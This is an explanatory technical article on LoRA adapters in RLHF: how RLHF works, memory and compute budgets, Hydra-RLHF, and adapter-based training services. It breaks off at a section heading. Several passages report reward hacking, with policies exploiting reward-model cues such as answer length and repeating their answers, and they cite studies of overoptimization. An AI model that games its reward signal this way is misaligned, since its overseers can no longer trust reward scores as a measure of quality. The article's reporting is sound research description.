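# LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback

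## How RLHF works and how low-rank adapters work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed to train a large model. It freezes the model's existing weights, the numbers that ordinary training would adjust, and trains a small set of added weights instead. LoRA is one of several parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods, which freeze most of a model and train a small number of existing or added weights. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, updates all the model's weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the de facto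 standard PEFT method.

LoRA is useful in RLHF because classic RLHF keeps four large models in memory at once and trains two of them, and LoRA makes this possible on far less hardware. It is harder to establish whether the resulting model is as good as one with all its weights trained, partly because researchers measure quality in several ways that do not always agree.

### The three stages of RLHF

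A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a huge body of text. A model that predicts web pages well does not necessarily answer questions well, and RLHF is one remedy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a recipe that earlier researchers had used for summarizing text and applied it to general instructions. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and named the resulting model InstructGPT.

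The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that the contractors had written for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

The second stage produces the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Write y_w for the response that the labeler preferred and y_l for the other one. The loss for one pair is

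loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training widens the gap wherever the model has ranked a pair wrongly or too timidly. Since only differences enter the loss, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

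In the third stage the language model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. It receives prompts without any human answer attached (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), writes responses, and gets a score for each from the reward model. Training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of their ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times likelier than the reference model to write some response, the reward for that response falls by 2.3β. *Direct Preference Optimization*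 (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximize this objective directly because picking a token is a discrete step that has no gradient, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, estimates whether each token led to a better or worse result than expected (the "advantage"), and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. PPO also clips the ratio between the new probability and the old one, so that the objective offers no further gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This discourages large changes after each batch of samples, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the model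 as it was at the start of training.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list the four models that PPO needs at minimum:

| Model | What it does during PPO | Where it starts | Trained in PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | The fine-tuned model from stage one | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | The same fine-tuned model | No |
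| Reward model | Scores the responses | The result of stage two | No |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come, so that PPO can tell a good outcome from an expected one | A copy of the reward model | Yes |

### Why a trained weight costs more than a frozen one

At 16-bit precision, a model weight takes 2 bytes to store for use and about 16 bytes to train. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the 16 bytes for mixed-precision training with Adam, a common optimizer. The weight takes 2 bytes, and so does its gradient, which records how the loss would change if the weight moved a little. To choose the size of each step, Adam uses two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and each average takes 4 bytes. The last 4 bytes hold a high-precision copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.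 By this count, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights needs 3 GB to run and at least 24 GB to train. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure.

A frozen weight needs no gradient of its own and no optimizer state, so it stays at 2 bytes.

### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of inputs to give a vector of outputs. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix itself and that a product of two thin matrices can express it:

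W′ = W + (α/r) · B A

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. Training updates only A and B, which together form the adapter. W stays frozen, and the frozen model is called the base model. The constant α scales the adapter's effect, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes.

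A model with several billion weights typically has matrices of about 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning of one matrix that size trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536, or 1/256 as many. At 16 bytes per trained weight, full fine-tuning needs about 268 MB of memory for the matrix. LoRA needs 34 MB for the frozen weights and 1 MB for the adapter and its training state.

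However long training runs, B A can never have a rank above r, which limits the change in the matrix to at most eight independent directions in this example. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. Those were supervised tasks with fixed correct outputs, so the results don't establish how much rank reinforcement learning needs.

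Real savings are smaller than the count of trained weights suggests. Memory must still hold the base model, and also the activations, the intermediate results that training stores on the way forward so as to compute gradients on the way back. The gradient has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, report a measurement on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 in which memory fell from about 60 GB to about 23 GB. Optimizer state accounted for some 25 GB of the saving and gradients for 14 GB. (The 16-byte count would put full fine-tuning above 100 GB, so that run presumably stored its optimizer state at lower precision.)

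LoRA's effect on training speed is less clear. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that, contrary to a common belief, LoRA adds arithmetic, because every adapted layer performs extra multiplications. Training can still finish sooner when it is spread across many processors, because they have less data to exchange. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

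Before training, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, so the product B A is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. In RLHF, the policy therefore starts out identical to the reference model, and the KL penalty starts at zero.

Setting both matrices to zero would also leave the model unchanged at first, but the adapter could never learn. The gradient for B is proportional to A, and the gradient for A is proportional to B, so if both matrices are zero, both gradients stay zero. If only B is zero, the first step changes B, and A can change from then on. Starting with a random B and a zero A also works in principle. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compared the two options and found that zeroing B gave better results on average, probably because it tolerates larger learning rates. Neither matrix has to start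 at exactly zero. In the experiments in *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025), random values in both matrices disturbed the model slightly at first, and fine-tuning then corrected the disturbance. In RLHF, however, the policy would then no longer exactly match the reference model at the first step.

The product B A has the same shape as W, so after training an engineer can add the two and store the sum as a model of the original size and speed. Subtracting B A recovers the original. Adapters can also stay separate, which is useful for keeping many versions of one model. Hu and colleagues report that a GPT-3 adapter takes 35 MB and the model takes 350 GB, so a hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB with separate adapters, compared with 35 TB as full copies. During RLHF, switching off the policy's separate adapter gives the reference model, and Santacroce and colleagues built their Hydra-RLHF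 system on this property.

### Related methods

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compressed the base model, which LoRA freezes but does not shrink. It stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, converted them back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needed them, and trained ordinary 16-bit adapters on top. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on a single GPU.

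Layer freezing adds no weights. It trains some of the model's layers in full and fixes the others; one baseline for GPT-2 updated only the last two. Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and trains a short series of vectors placed before the input, as if they were extra words. Li and colleagues note that these vectors lengthen every input, which adds computation each time the model runs, whereas a merged LoRA adapter avoids this.

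Other methods change the learning algorithm, and any of them can use adapters. REINFORCE is much older and simpler than PPO. It raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average reward. It does not use clipping and does not require a critic.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is closer to PPO but also drops the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, that answer gets a large positive advantage and the other seven get small negative ones. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3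 Technical Report* (2024), so removing it frees a good deal of memory.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. Putting the expression into the pairwise loss above gives

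loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

and the policy can train on stored preference pairs as if on a classification task. The reference model remains, while the reward model and critic are gone.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. RLVR is distinct from RLHF, so findings about adapters under RLVR may not fully carry over to learned rewards.

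### What the measurements mean

Four kinds of number recur in comparisons between adapters and full fine-tuning.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in training in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the human chose. Random guessing would give 50%, and 100% is unrealistic because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on comparisons from some of them predicted those same labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 69.6%. Accuracy in the low seventies can therefore be close to the maximum achievable on such data.

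The reward reached is the average score that the reward model gives the policy's responses. It takes little compute to measure and shows whether the optimization is working. Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable because each model has its own zero point and scale. A deeper problem is that the policy was trained to raise this score.

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy trained to maximize its score will find responses that the model overrates. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization. Santacroce and colleagues encountered it with questions and answers from StackExchange. The most upvoted answers tended to be longer, which gave the reward model an easy cue that had little to do with quality, and the policies often learned to repeat their answers during PPO.

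Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. A reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the human raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, smaller "proxy" reward models trained on those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. The true reward, as the large model scored it, first rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

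d · (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and every step beyond that makes the model worse by the standard that matters. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better true rewards. The KL penalty did less than one might hope. It made the true reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would, but bought no better true reward at a given distance from the start. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

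More recent work ties the safe distance to the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only about double the divergence worth allowing. The experiments picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train one with PPO, so applying the law to a PPO run is an extrapolation. The law is still a reason to distrust very high rewards that rest on small preference datasets. It also means that if a LoRA run ends with a lower reward than full fine-tuning, the gap alone does not show which model people would prefer.

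Win rate addresses that question more directly. A judge sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The result also depends on the judge. Many studies use a language model such as GPT-4 as the judge to save money, and Dettmers and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges mostly ranked chatbots in the same order but sometimes disagreed strongly.

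Scores on outside tests, such as reading comprehension or school-style exam questions, show what else changed as the model was trained to produce answers its judges prefer. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several of these tests, including the reading test SQuAD and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced them by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Test scores and judges' preferences can also disagree. Among the chatbots that Dettmers and colleagues trained, a strong result on the exam benchmark MMLU did not imply a strong result in conversation, or vice versa.

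## Hydra-RLHF: running PPO on one copy of the model

PPO uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. The reference model is a copy of the policy from before training, and the reward model is a copy of the critic from before training. Full fine-tuning needs these separate copies because it overwrites the original weights, whereas LoRA trains adapters and leaves those weights unchanged. In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft used this property to build Hydra-RLHF, which runs all of PPO on a single base model.

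### The memory budget

The following memory budget is the author's own calculation for Llama 7B, which has 6.74 billion weights. It uses the earlier figures of 16 bytes for a trained weight and 2 for a frozen one, and leaves out activations. Full fine-tuning trains two models of that size and keeps two more frozen, so it needs 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 bytes per weight, or 243 GB.

With LoRA, the total depends on the size of the adapters. Santacroce and colleagues put adapters of rank 128 on all linear layers, which is a high rank for LoRA. Each of Llama's 32 layers has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three of 4,096 by 11,008, so one adapter holds

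32 × 128 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 320 million weights,

nearly 5% of the base model. The policy and the critic need one each. At 16 bytes per trained weight, the pair takes 10 GB, which adds about 1.5 bytes for every weight of the base model.

| Arrangement | Bytes per base weight | Total | Predicted per GPU | Reported per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, four models | 36 | 243 GB | 94 | 111.8 (an estimate) |
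| LoRA, four separate models | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 | 64 GB | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| One shared base, two adapters (Hydra-PPO) | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 24 GB | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| One shared base, one adapter | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 19 GB | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The last column shows the model memory reported in the paper, and the column before it shows the calculation adjusted to the paper's set-up. Santacroce and colleagues used a machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs and ZeRO-1, which divides Adam's 12 bytes per trained weight among the GPUs and keeps a full copy of everything else on each one. Each trained weight therefore takes up 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5 bytes on each GPU. If the paper uses binary gigabytes (1.07 billion bytes each), as memory tools usually do, the calculation matches all three measured figures to within 0.3 GB.

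The paper's total memory figures are higher because they include activations and other temporary data. PPO with LoRA on four separate models ("LoRA-PPO") used 68.0 GB per GPU, and Hydra-PPO used 71.1 GB. Hydra-PPO used more only because it processed four responses at a time, while LoRA-PPO processed one. Activations took 52.8 GB of Hydra-PPO's total, or 13.2 GB per response, close to LoRA-PPO's 12.5 GB. At a batch size of one, Hydra-PPO would therefore need roughly 31 GB, less than half of what LoRA-PPO used.

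The total for full fine-tuning, 220 GB per GPU, is much less certain. That run would not fit on the machine, so the researchers ran the smaller OPT-1.3B with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, then scaled up the full fine-tuning result by the ratio between the two models' LoRA-PPO figures. The estimate includes 101.3 GB of activations, eight times as much as LoRA-PPO at the same batch size. This gap is hard to explain because both methods store much the same activations, though temporary buffers for gradients and the optimizer may account for part of it. The 220 GB total is close to the 243 GB in the table only by coincidence, since the 220 GB figure includes activations and divides the optimizer state across GPUs, while the 243 GB figure does neither.

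### Switching the adapter off

For an input x, an adapted layer computes W x from the base model and adds (α/r) · B A x from the adapter. The software computes the two terms separately, so it can skip the second. The layer then returns W x, as it did before PPO began.

To compute the KL penalty, PPO needs the probability of each sampled token under both the policy and the reference model. The system generates a response with the adapter on and records the policy's probabilities. It then runs the finished response through the same model with the adapter off to get the reference model's probabilities. This second pass adds no computation, because it would also be needed with a separate reference model. Sharing the model saves the memory that a second full copy would take up, 13.5 GB in this case.

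The critic and the reward model can share weights in the same way. If PPO trains only an adapter on the critic, switching that adapter off gives back the reward model. If PPO also trained the critic's output layer directly, the original reward model would be lost.

Santacroce and colleagues call this technique Dynamic LoRA. Applying it to both pairs reduces the number of stored models from four to two. They report that it performs as well as LoRA-PPO and saves about 20% of memory. By the budget above, storing two fewer copies would save 37% of the 68 GB total, but the percentage is smaller with larger batches because their activations take up more of the memory.

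### Two adapters and two heads

Two base models remain at this point, because the policy and the critic grew out of different checkpoints. Hydra merges them. Its base model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same internal layers. The language head gives probabilities for the next token, and the reward head gives a score. One round of PPO then goes as follows:

1. With the policy's adapter on, the model generates responses through the language head.
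2. With the critic's adapter on instead, it reads the responses, and the reward head gives the critic's predictions.
3. With both adapters off, it reads them again. The language head now supplies the reference probabilities and the reward head supplies the actual score.
4. PPO combines these numbers into advantages and updates the two adapters.

The starting checkpoint therefore has to be good at both generating responses and scoring them. Santacroce and colleagues trained it on the sum of the standard imitation loss on the preferred answer and the pairwise reward-model loss, with the pairwise loss usually weighted at 0.1. An existing chat model and a separately trained reward model cannot simply replace this jointly trained checkpoint.

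The joint training also restricts the data, because every example needs both a preferred and a rejected answer. This rules out ordinary demonstration datasets. Where people have ranked several answers, only pairs that include the top-ranked one are usable, because the language head would otherwise learn to imitate lower-ranked answers. The reward model also has to be as large as the policy. Developers often use a smaller reward model to save memory, and Hydra saves less memory when compared with that setup.

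Hydra reduces memory use only in the PPO stage. The researchers updated all the weights when they trained the starting checkpoint, and that stage now needs more memory than PPO. They also tried LoRA for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and judged it worse than full fine-tuning, but their evidence is mixed. Against LoRA-PPO, the Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA won less often than the fully fine-tuned one on two datasets, about as often on a third and more often on the fourth.

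### Results on Llama 7B and OPT-1.3B

The main experiments used four datasets: instructions with answers ranked by GPT-4, open-source assistant dialogues, summaries of Reddit posts, and StackExchange questions. GPT-4 judged the methods' answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The researchers first showed it two answers side by side, but swapping the order often changed the verdict. They then had it grade each answer alone three times, from 0 to 9, and compared the average grades. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other four, with a tie counted as half a win.

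| Method | Llama 7B, four datasets | OPT-1.3B, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.55 | 49.08 |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.68 | 56.6 |
| Hydra's joint checkpoint, before PPO | 48.50 | 43.49 |
| Hydra-PPO with one shared adapter | 46.50 | 47.49 |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.52 | 52.33 |

On Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO leads LoRA-PPO by almost five points overall, but part of that lead is doubtful. The paper gives Hydra-PPO an average win rate of 61.58 on summarization, but the head-to-head results it reports for that dataset average 55.9. When the two methods' summaries were compared directly, LoRA-PPO won 42.6% of comparisons and Hydra-PPO won 36.8%. Recomputing both methods' summarization scores from the head-to-head results cuts the overall lead to about three points. Hydra-PPO's clearest win over LoRA-PPO was on StackExchange, by 51.8% to 36.8%. Hydra-PPO also avoided the repeated answers mentioned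 earlier, which persisted in LoRA-PPO despite several attempts to fix them.

Santacroce and colleagues suggest that Hydra did better because joint training produced a better reward model. With Llama 7B, the reward model's accuracy did rise on all four datasets, but the pattern of gains does not fit this explanation well. By far the largest gain, from 76.75% to 85.51%, was on the assistant dialogues, where Hydra-PPO and LoRA-PPO practically tied.

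The order reverses on OPT-1.3B, where LoRA-PPO leads by more than four points. This seems to be because Hydra's joint checkpoint was well behind ordinary supervised fine-tuning before PPO began. PPO improved it by almost nine points, slightly more than LoRA-PPO gained over its starting point. The researchers suspect that a model this small has trouble learning to write responses and judge them at the same time.

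Sharing one adapter between the policy and the critic saved a little more memory and time but performed worse on both models than using separate adapters. Training was highly unstable, and finding workable settings took repeated attempts. Sharing the base model during supervised training had not caused such problems on Llama 7B. PPO may be more sensitive because the policy and the critic update the same few weights in different directions while each depends on the other's output.

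The StackExchange results also contain a clear case of reward hacking. LoRA-PPO beat the model it started from in 89.8% of comparisons when scored by the reward model used in its training, but in GPT-4's evaluation the starting model won slightly more often, by 46.4% to 42.0%.

These results don't show whether LoRA produces as good a model as full fine-tuning. Santacroce and colleagues used full fine-tuning in PPO only for the memory estimate on OPT-1.3B, and left it out of the win-rate comparisons because of its "extreme cost". Their claim that Hydra maintains performance is relative to LoRA-PPO. Google's PE-RLHF study later measured both the savings and the quality against full fine-tuning.

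### Why training gets cheaper and generation does not

For sequences of 800 tokens, Hydra-PPO cut the time per response from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. Nearly all of the gain came from inference, the part of the loop that runs the models without training them, which fell from 17.23 seconds to 4.88. Updating the weights still took about 1.5 seconds. Inference sped up because the memory that Hydra freed made room for four responses at a time. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and responses generated together can share each read. Hydra does not reduce the arithmetic per response, and LoRA-PPO could also generate more responses at a time on a GPU with more memory.

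LoRA does reduce the arithmetic of training, by about a third. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that sells fine-tuning, derives the figure by counting multiplications for one N by N weight matrix. Full fine-tuning needs three operations per token:

- The forward pass multiplies the input by W, at a cost of N².
- The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of W, so that earlier layers can learn. This costs another N².
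- The backward pass also computes the gradient of W itself, for a further N².

LoRA needs the first two operations, because the signal still has to travel through the frozen matrix in both directions. It skips the third because W will not change. The adapter's two matrices hold N × R weights each, where R is the rank, and each goes through all three operations, which adds 6NR. The ratio of LoRA's arithmetic to that of full fine-tuning is

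(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For N = 4,096, this comes to 67% at rank 8 and 73% at Hydra's rank of 128. LoRA would lose its advantage at a rank of N/6, or about 683. The count leaves out the attention computation between tokens, which is the same for both methods, so the real saving is smaller on long texts. LoRA's adapter does add arithmetic, as He and colleagues pointed out, but at ordinary ranks the skipped gradient saves more than the adapter adds.

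Generation has no backward pass, so LoRA saves no computation there. Each new token still passes through the whole base model, which takes N² operations per matrix, and an unmerged adapter adds 2NR. At rank 128, that is 6% more arithmetic than without LoRA. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes the extra arithmetic, but generation still takes as much as it would without LoRA.

This limits how much LoRA can speed up RLHF. In the LoRA-PPO run, updates took 1.52 of the 18.75 seconds. If update time is proportional to arithmetic, the updates would have taken about 2.1 seconds with full fine-tuning, so LoRA shortened the whole cycle by about 3%. The proportions vary between systems, but generation is usually the largest part. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) found in *trlX* that generation can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass. RadixArk's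 *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a current system for large-scale reinforcement learning in which generation still dominates the running time.

### Sharing frozen layers

The trlX library uses the name "Hydra" for a different method, which needs no adapters. It freezes the lower layers of the model and trains the upper ones. The policy, the critic and the reference model share the frozen layers, so only the upper layers need separate copies.

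Freezing the lower layers saves some computation that adapter switching cannot. The frozen layers produce the same output for the policy and the reference model, so one pass through them serves both. With an adapter in every layer, the outputs diverge from the first layer onward, so the reference model needs a full pass of its own. But layer freezing needs the full 16 bytes of memory for every weight in the layers it trains, and it cannot change the lower part of the model.

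Havrilla and colleagues tested how much of a model they could freeze while training it to write text with a particular sentiment. Their models had 125 million to 20 billion weights. At every size, they could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward, which saved nearly 50% of the memory in the larger models. Training only the last two layers lowered the best reward, more so in the larger models. LoRA also reached the maximum reward, at rank 1. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, it trained 0.03% of them and cut memory use to a third. However, the task was simple, and they measured quality only by reward in this test.

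The trlX experiments also directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, using an offline method called ILQL. Offline methods learn from stored responses, so the model doesn't generate any during the training loop. On Anthropic's helpful dialogues, the 6.9-billion-weight model reached its best reward in 286 minutes with full fine-tuning and 58 minutes with LoRA, both on 16 GPUs. LoRA's best reward was slightly higher, at −1.68 against −1.77. The fivefold difference in time is far more than a one-third cut in arithmetic can explain. Time to the best reward also depends on how many steps the run needs, and the LoRA run used its own learning rate.

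### Adapter switching in current software

Turning adapters on and off is now routine. Hugging Face's Transformers, the most widely used open-source library for language models, has one command to select among the adapters attached to a model and another to disable them all (*Transformers documentation*).

Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, TRL, can run all of PPO on one base model. According to *PEFT Integration*, the user trains a reward model as an adapter, loads it onto the base model, and adds a second adapter for PPO. The same base then supplies the policy's outputs, the reference model's outputs and the rewards. TRL's reward model is the base with an adapter switched on, whereas Hydra's is the base with all adapters switched off. TRL therefore only requires the reward adapter and the policy to share a base model, and doesn't need a checkpoint that can both generate text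 and score it. The same arrangement allows several reward adapters on one base.

TRL's example attaches the critic's output head to the policy model, so the policy and critic share an adapter, as in the least stable version of Hydra. Hugging Face marks the feature as experimental and warns that nobody has tested extensively whether training converges. Users can also compress the base model to 4 bits per weight. Llama 7B would then take 3.4 GB by the budget above, less than the rank-128 adapters and their training state take.

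### Sending only the adapter

Hydra uses one copy of the model for both training and generation. Large systems usually separate the two jobs, because software built for generation is much faster at it. A trainer updates the weights, and an inference engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, generates the responses. After every update, the engine has to receive the whole model with full fine-tuning, but with LoRA it can keep a copy of the base model and receive only the adapter.

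Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) measures the difference between sending an adapter and merging it into the base model, saving the complete model, then loading that into the engine.

| Model | What the engine loads | Size | Preparation and loading time | Generation speed once warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Rank-32 adapter | 252 MiB | 0.04 s | 15.6 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-4B | Merged model | 8.06 GB | 71.8 s | 20.6 tokens/s |
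| Qwen3-30B | Rank-16 adapter | 1.69 GB | 46.5 s | 5.7 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-30B | Merged model | 61.1 GB | 402.2 s | 6.9 tokens/s |

Sending the adapter made the step, including a short test of generation, 18.3 times faster for the smaller model and 2.85 times faster for the larger. But the merged models generated text 20% to 30% faster because they had no separate adapter to compute. Keeping the adapter separate therefore helps less when a system generates more text between updates.

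The comparison also uses a slow baseline, saving and reloading the complete model. In *Miles v0.1*, RadixArk reports copying all the weights of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model directly between groups of GPUs in 2.2 to 2.7 seconds, far less than either of Mind Lab's times for a model of that size. With fast connections, an adapter therefore saves only a few seconds per update on such a model. It could save more on a model of 744 billion weights, which took 58 seconds to copy by the standard method and 8.5 seconds by a faster one.

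Adapters also let the trainer and the engine store the base model at different precisions. One Miles recipe trains a 16-bit adapter while the engine holds the base at 8 bits. The adapter stays at 16 bits during generation, so rounding the base doesn't erase the small changes from each update.

### Many users on one base model

If the base model never changes, several users can share one copy. Thinking Machines sells shared access through Tinker, a programming interface for training with LoRA. *ThinkyMachines* (Kellogg, 2025), a commentary written at Tinker's launch, described it as the company's first product. Thinking Machines points out that an inference server can hold many adapters and generate with several of them in one batch, so customers don't each need their own copy of the model.

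Mind Lab's MinT offers a compatible interface. The user's program calls the service to generate responses, compute gradients or apply an update, and the service assigns the work to machines. Each trainer handles one user's policy at a time. To switch users, it saves the current adapter and its optimizer state and loads the next user's, while the base model stays in place. Switching saves time because a trainer that serves a single policy sits idle while that policy generates responses. In *MinT*, three GRPO runs on Qwen3-4B took 3,081 seconds one after another and 1,736 seconds when they shared the hardware. On Qwen3-30B, the time fell from 10,130 seconds to 7,008. Peak memory did not rise in either case.

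Miles has an experimental mode in which one training batch can mix examples from several adapters. *MARLaaS* (2026) combines many users' adapters during generation, because that phase takes the most time, and keeps training updates small so that it can switch quickly between tasks. Zhu and You (2026) emphasize record-keeping in *OpenTinker*, because an adapter changes throughout training and its optimizer state and training data have to stay matched to the right version. PPO, for instance, compares a token's new probability with its probability when it was generated, so attributing a response to the wrong version would distort the update.

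A service can store far more adapters than it can use at once. Mind Lab built a catalog of a million rank-1 adapters for Qwen3-30B, but the largest batch it tested used 64 different ones. A single server kept a few hundred in ordinary memory. It loaded others from storage one at a time, taking about 1.4 seconds each, so a burst of requests for rarely used adapters can leave users waiting.

### Models with a trillion weights

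The largest open models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, for example, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32.6 billion for any one token. Computation per token depends only on the weights used, but all the weights must be held in memory. Memory therefore becomes the main obstacle to training, and LoRA's savings matter most for these models. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K2 at 16 bytes per weight would take 16.6 TB before activations, while the frozen base model used in LoRA takes 2.1 TB at 16 bits per weight.

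Mind Lab trained Kimi K2 with LoRA and reinforcement learning on 64 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which have about 5.1 TB of memory in total. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answers, so this was RLVR and not RLHF. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* dates the run to December 2025 and reports results close to full-parameter training at about a tenth of the usual cost. Mind Lab's own account in *MinT* shows the reward over the course of the run, which establishes that the method works at this size, but it includes no full fine-tuning run on Kimi K2 for comparison.

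In the same paper, Mind Lab used LoRA to train GLM-5.1, another very large mixture-of-experts model, to produce working user interfaces. The reward covered interaction quality as well as outright failures, which is closer to the kind of judgment used in RLHF. Over 40 GRPO steps, the average reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.27, and by the last step 5 of 256 responses failed outright.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a LoRA run on 64 GB300 GPUs shared by the trainer and the inference engine. Full fine-tuning would need about 45 TB at 16 bytes per weight, more than twice what those GPUs hold. The engine used the model's original 4-bit weights and received only the adapters, in 16-bit form, after each step. In 12 hours, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 76.7% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school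 mathematics competition whose answers can also be checked.

A base model can still be too large for memory after it is frozen and compressed. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt to teach a 744-billion-parameter model to play Super Mario Bros. by training a 16-bit adapter on a 4-bit base. An early problem was that the 4-bit base exceeded the available memory.

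## LoRA-based PPO on AlpacaFarm: fewer GPUs and the question of regularization

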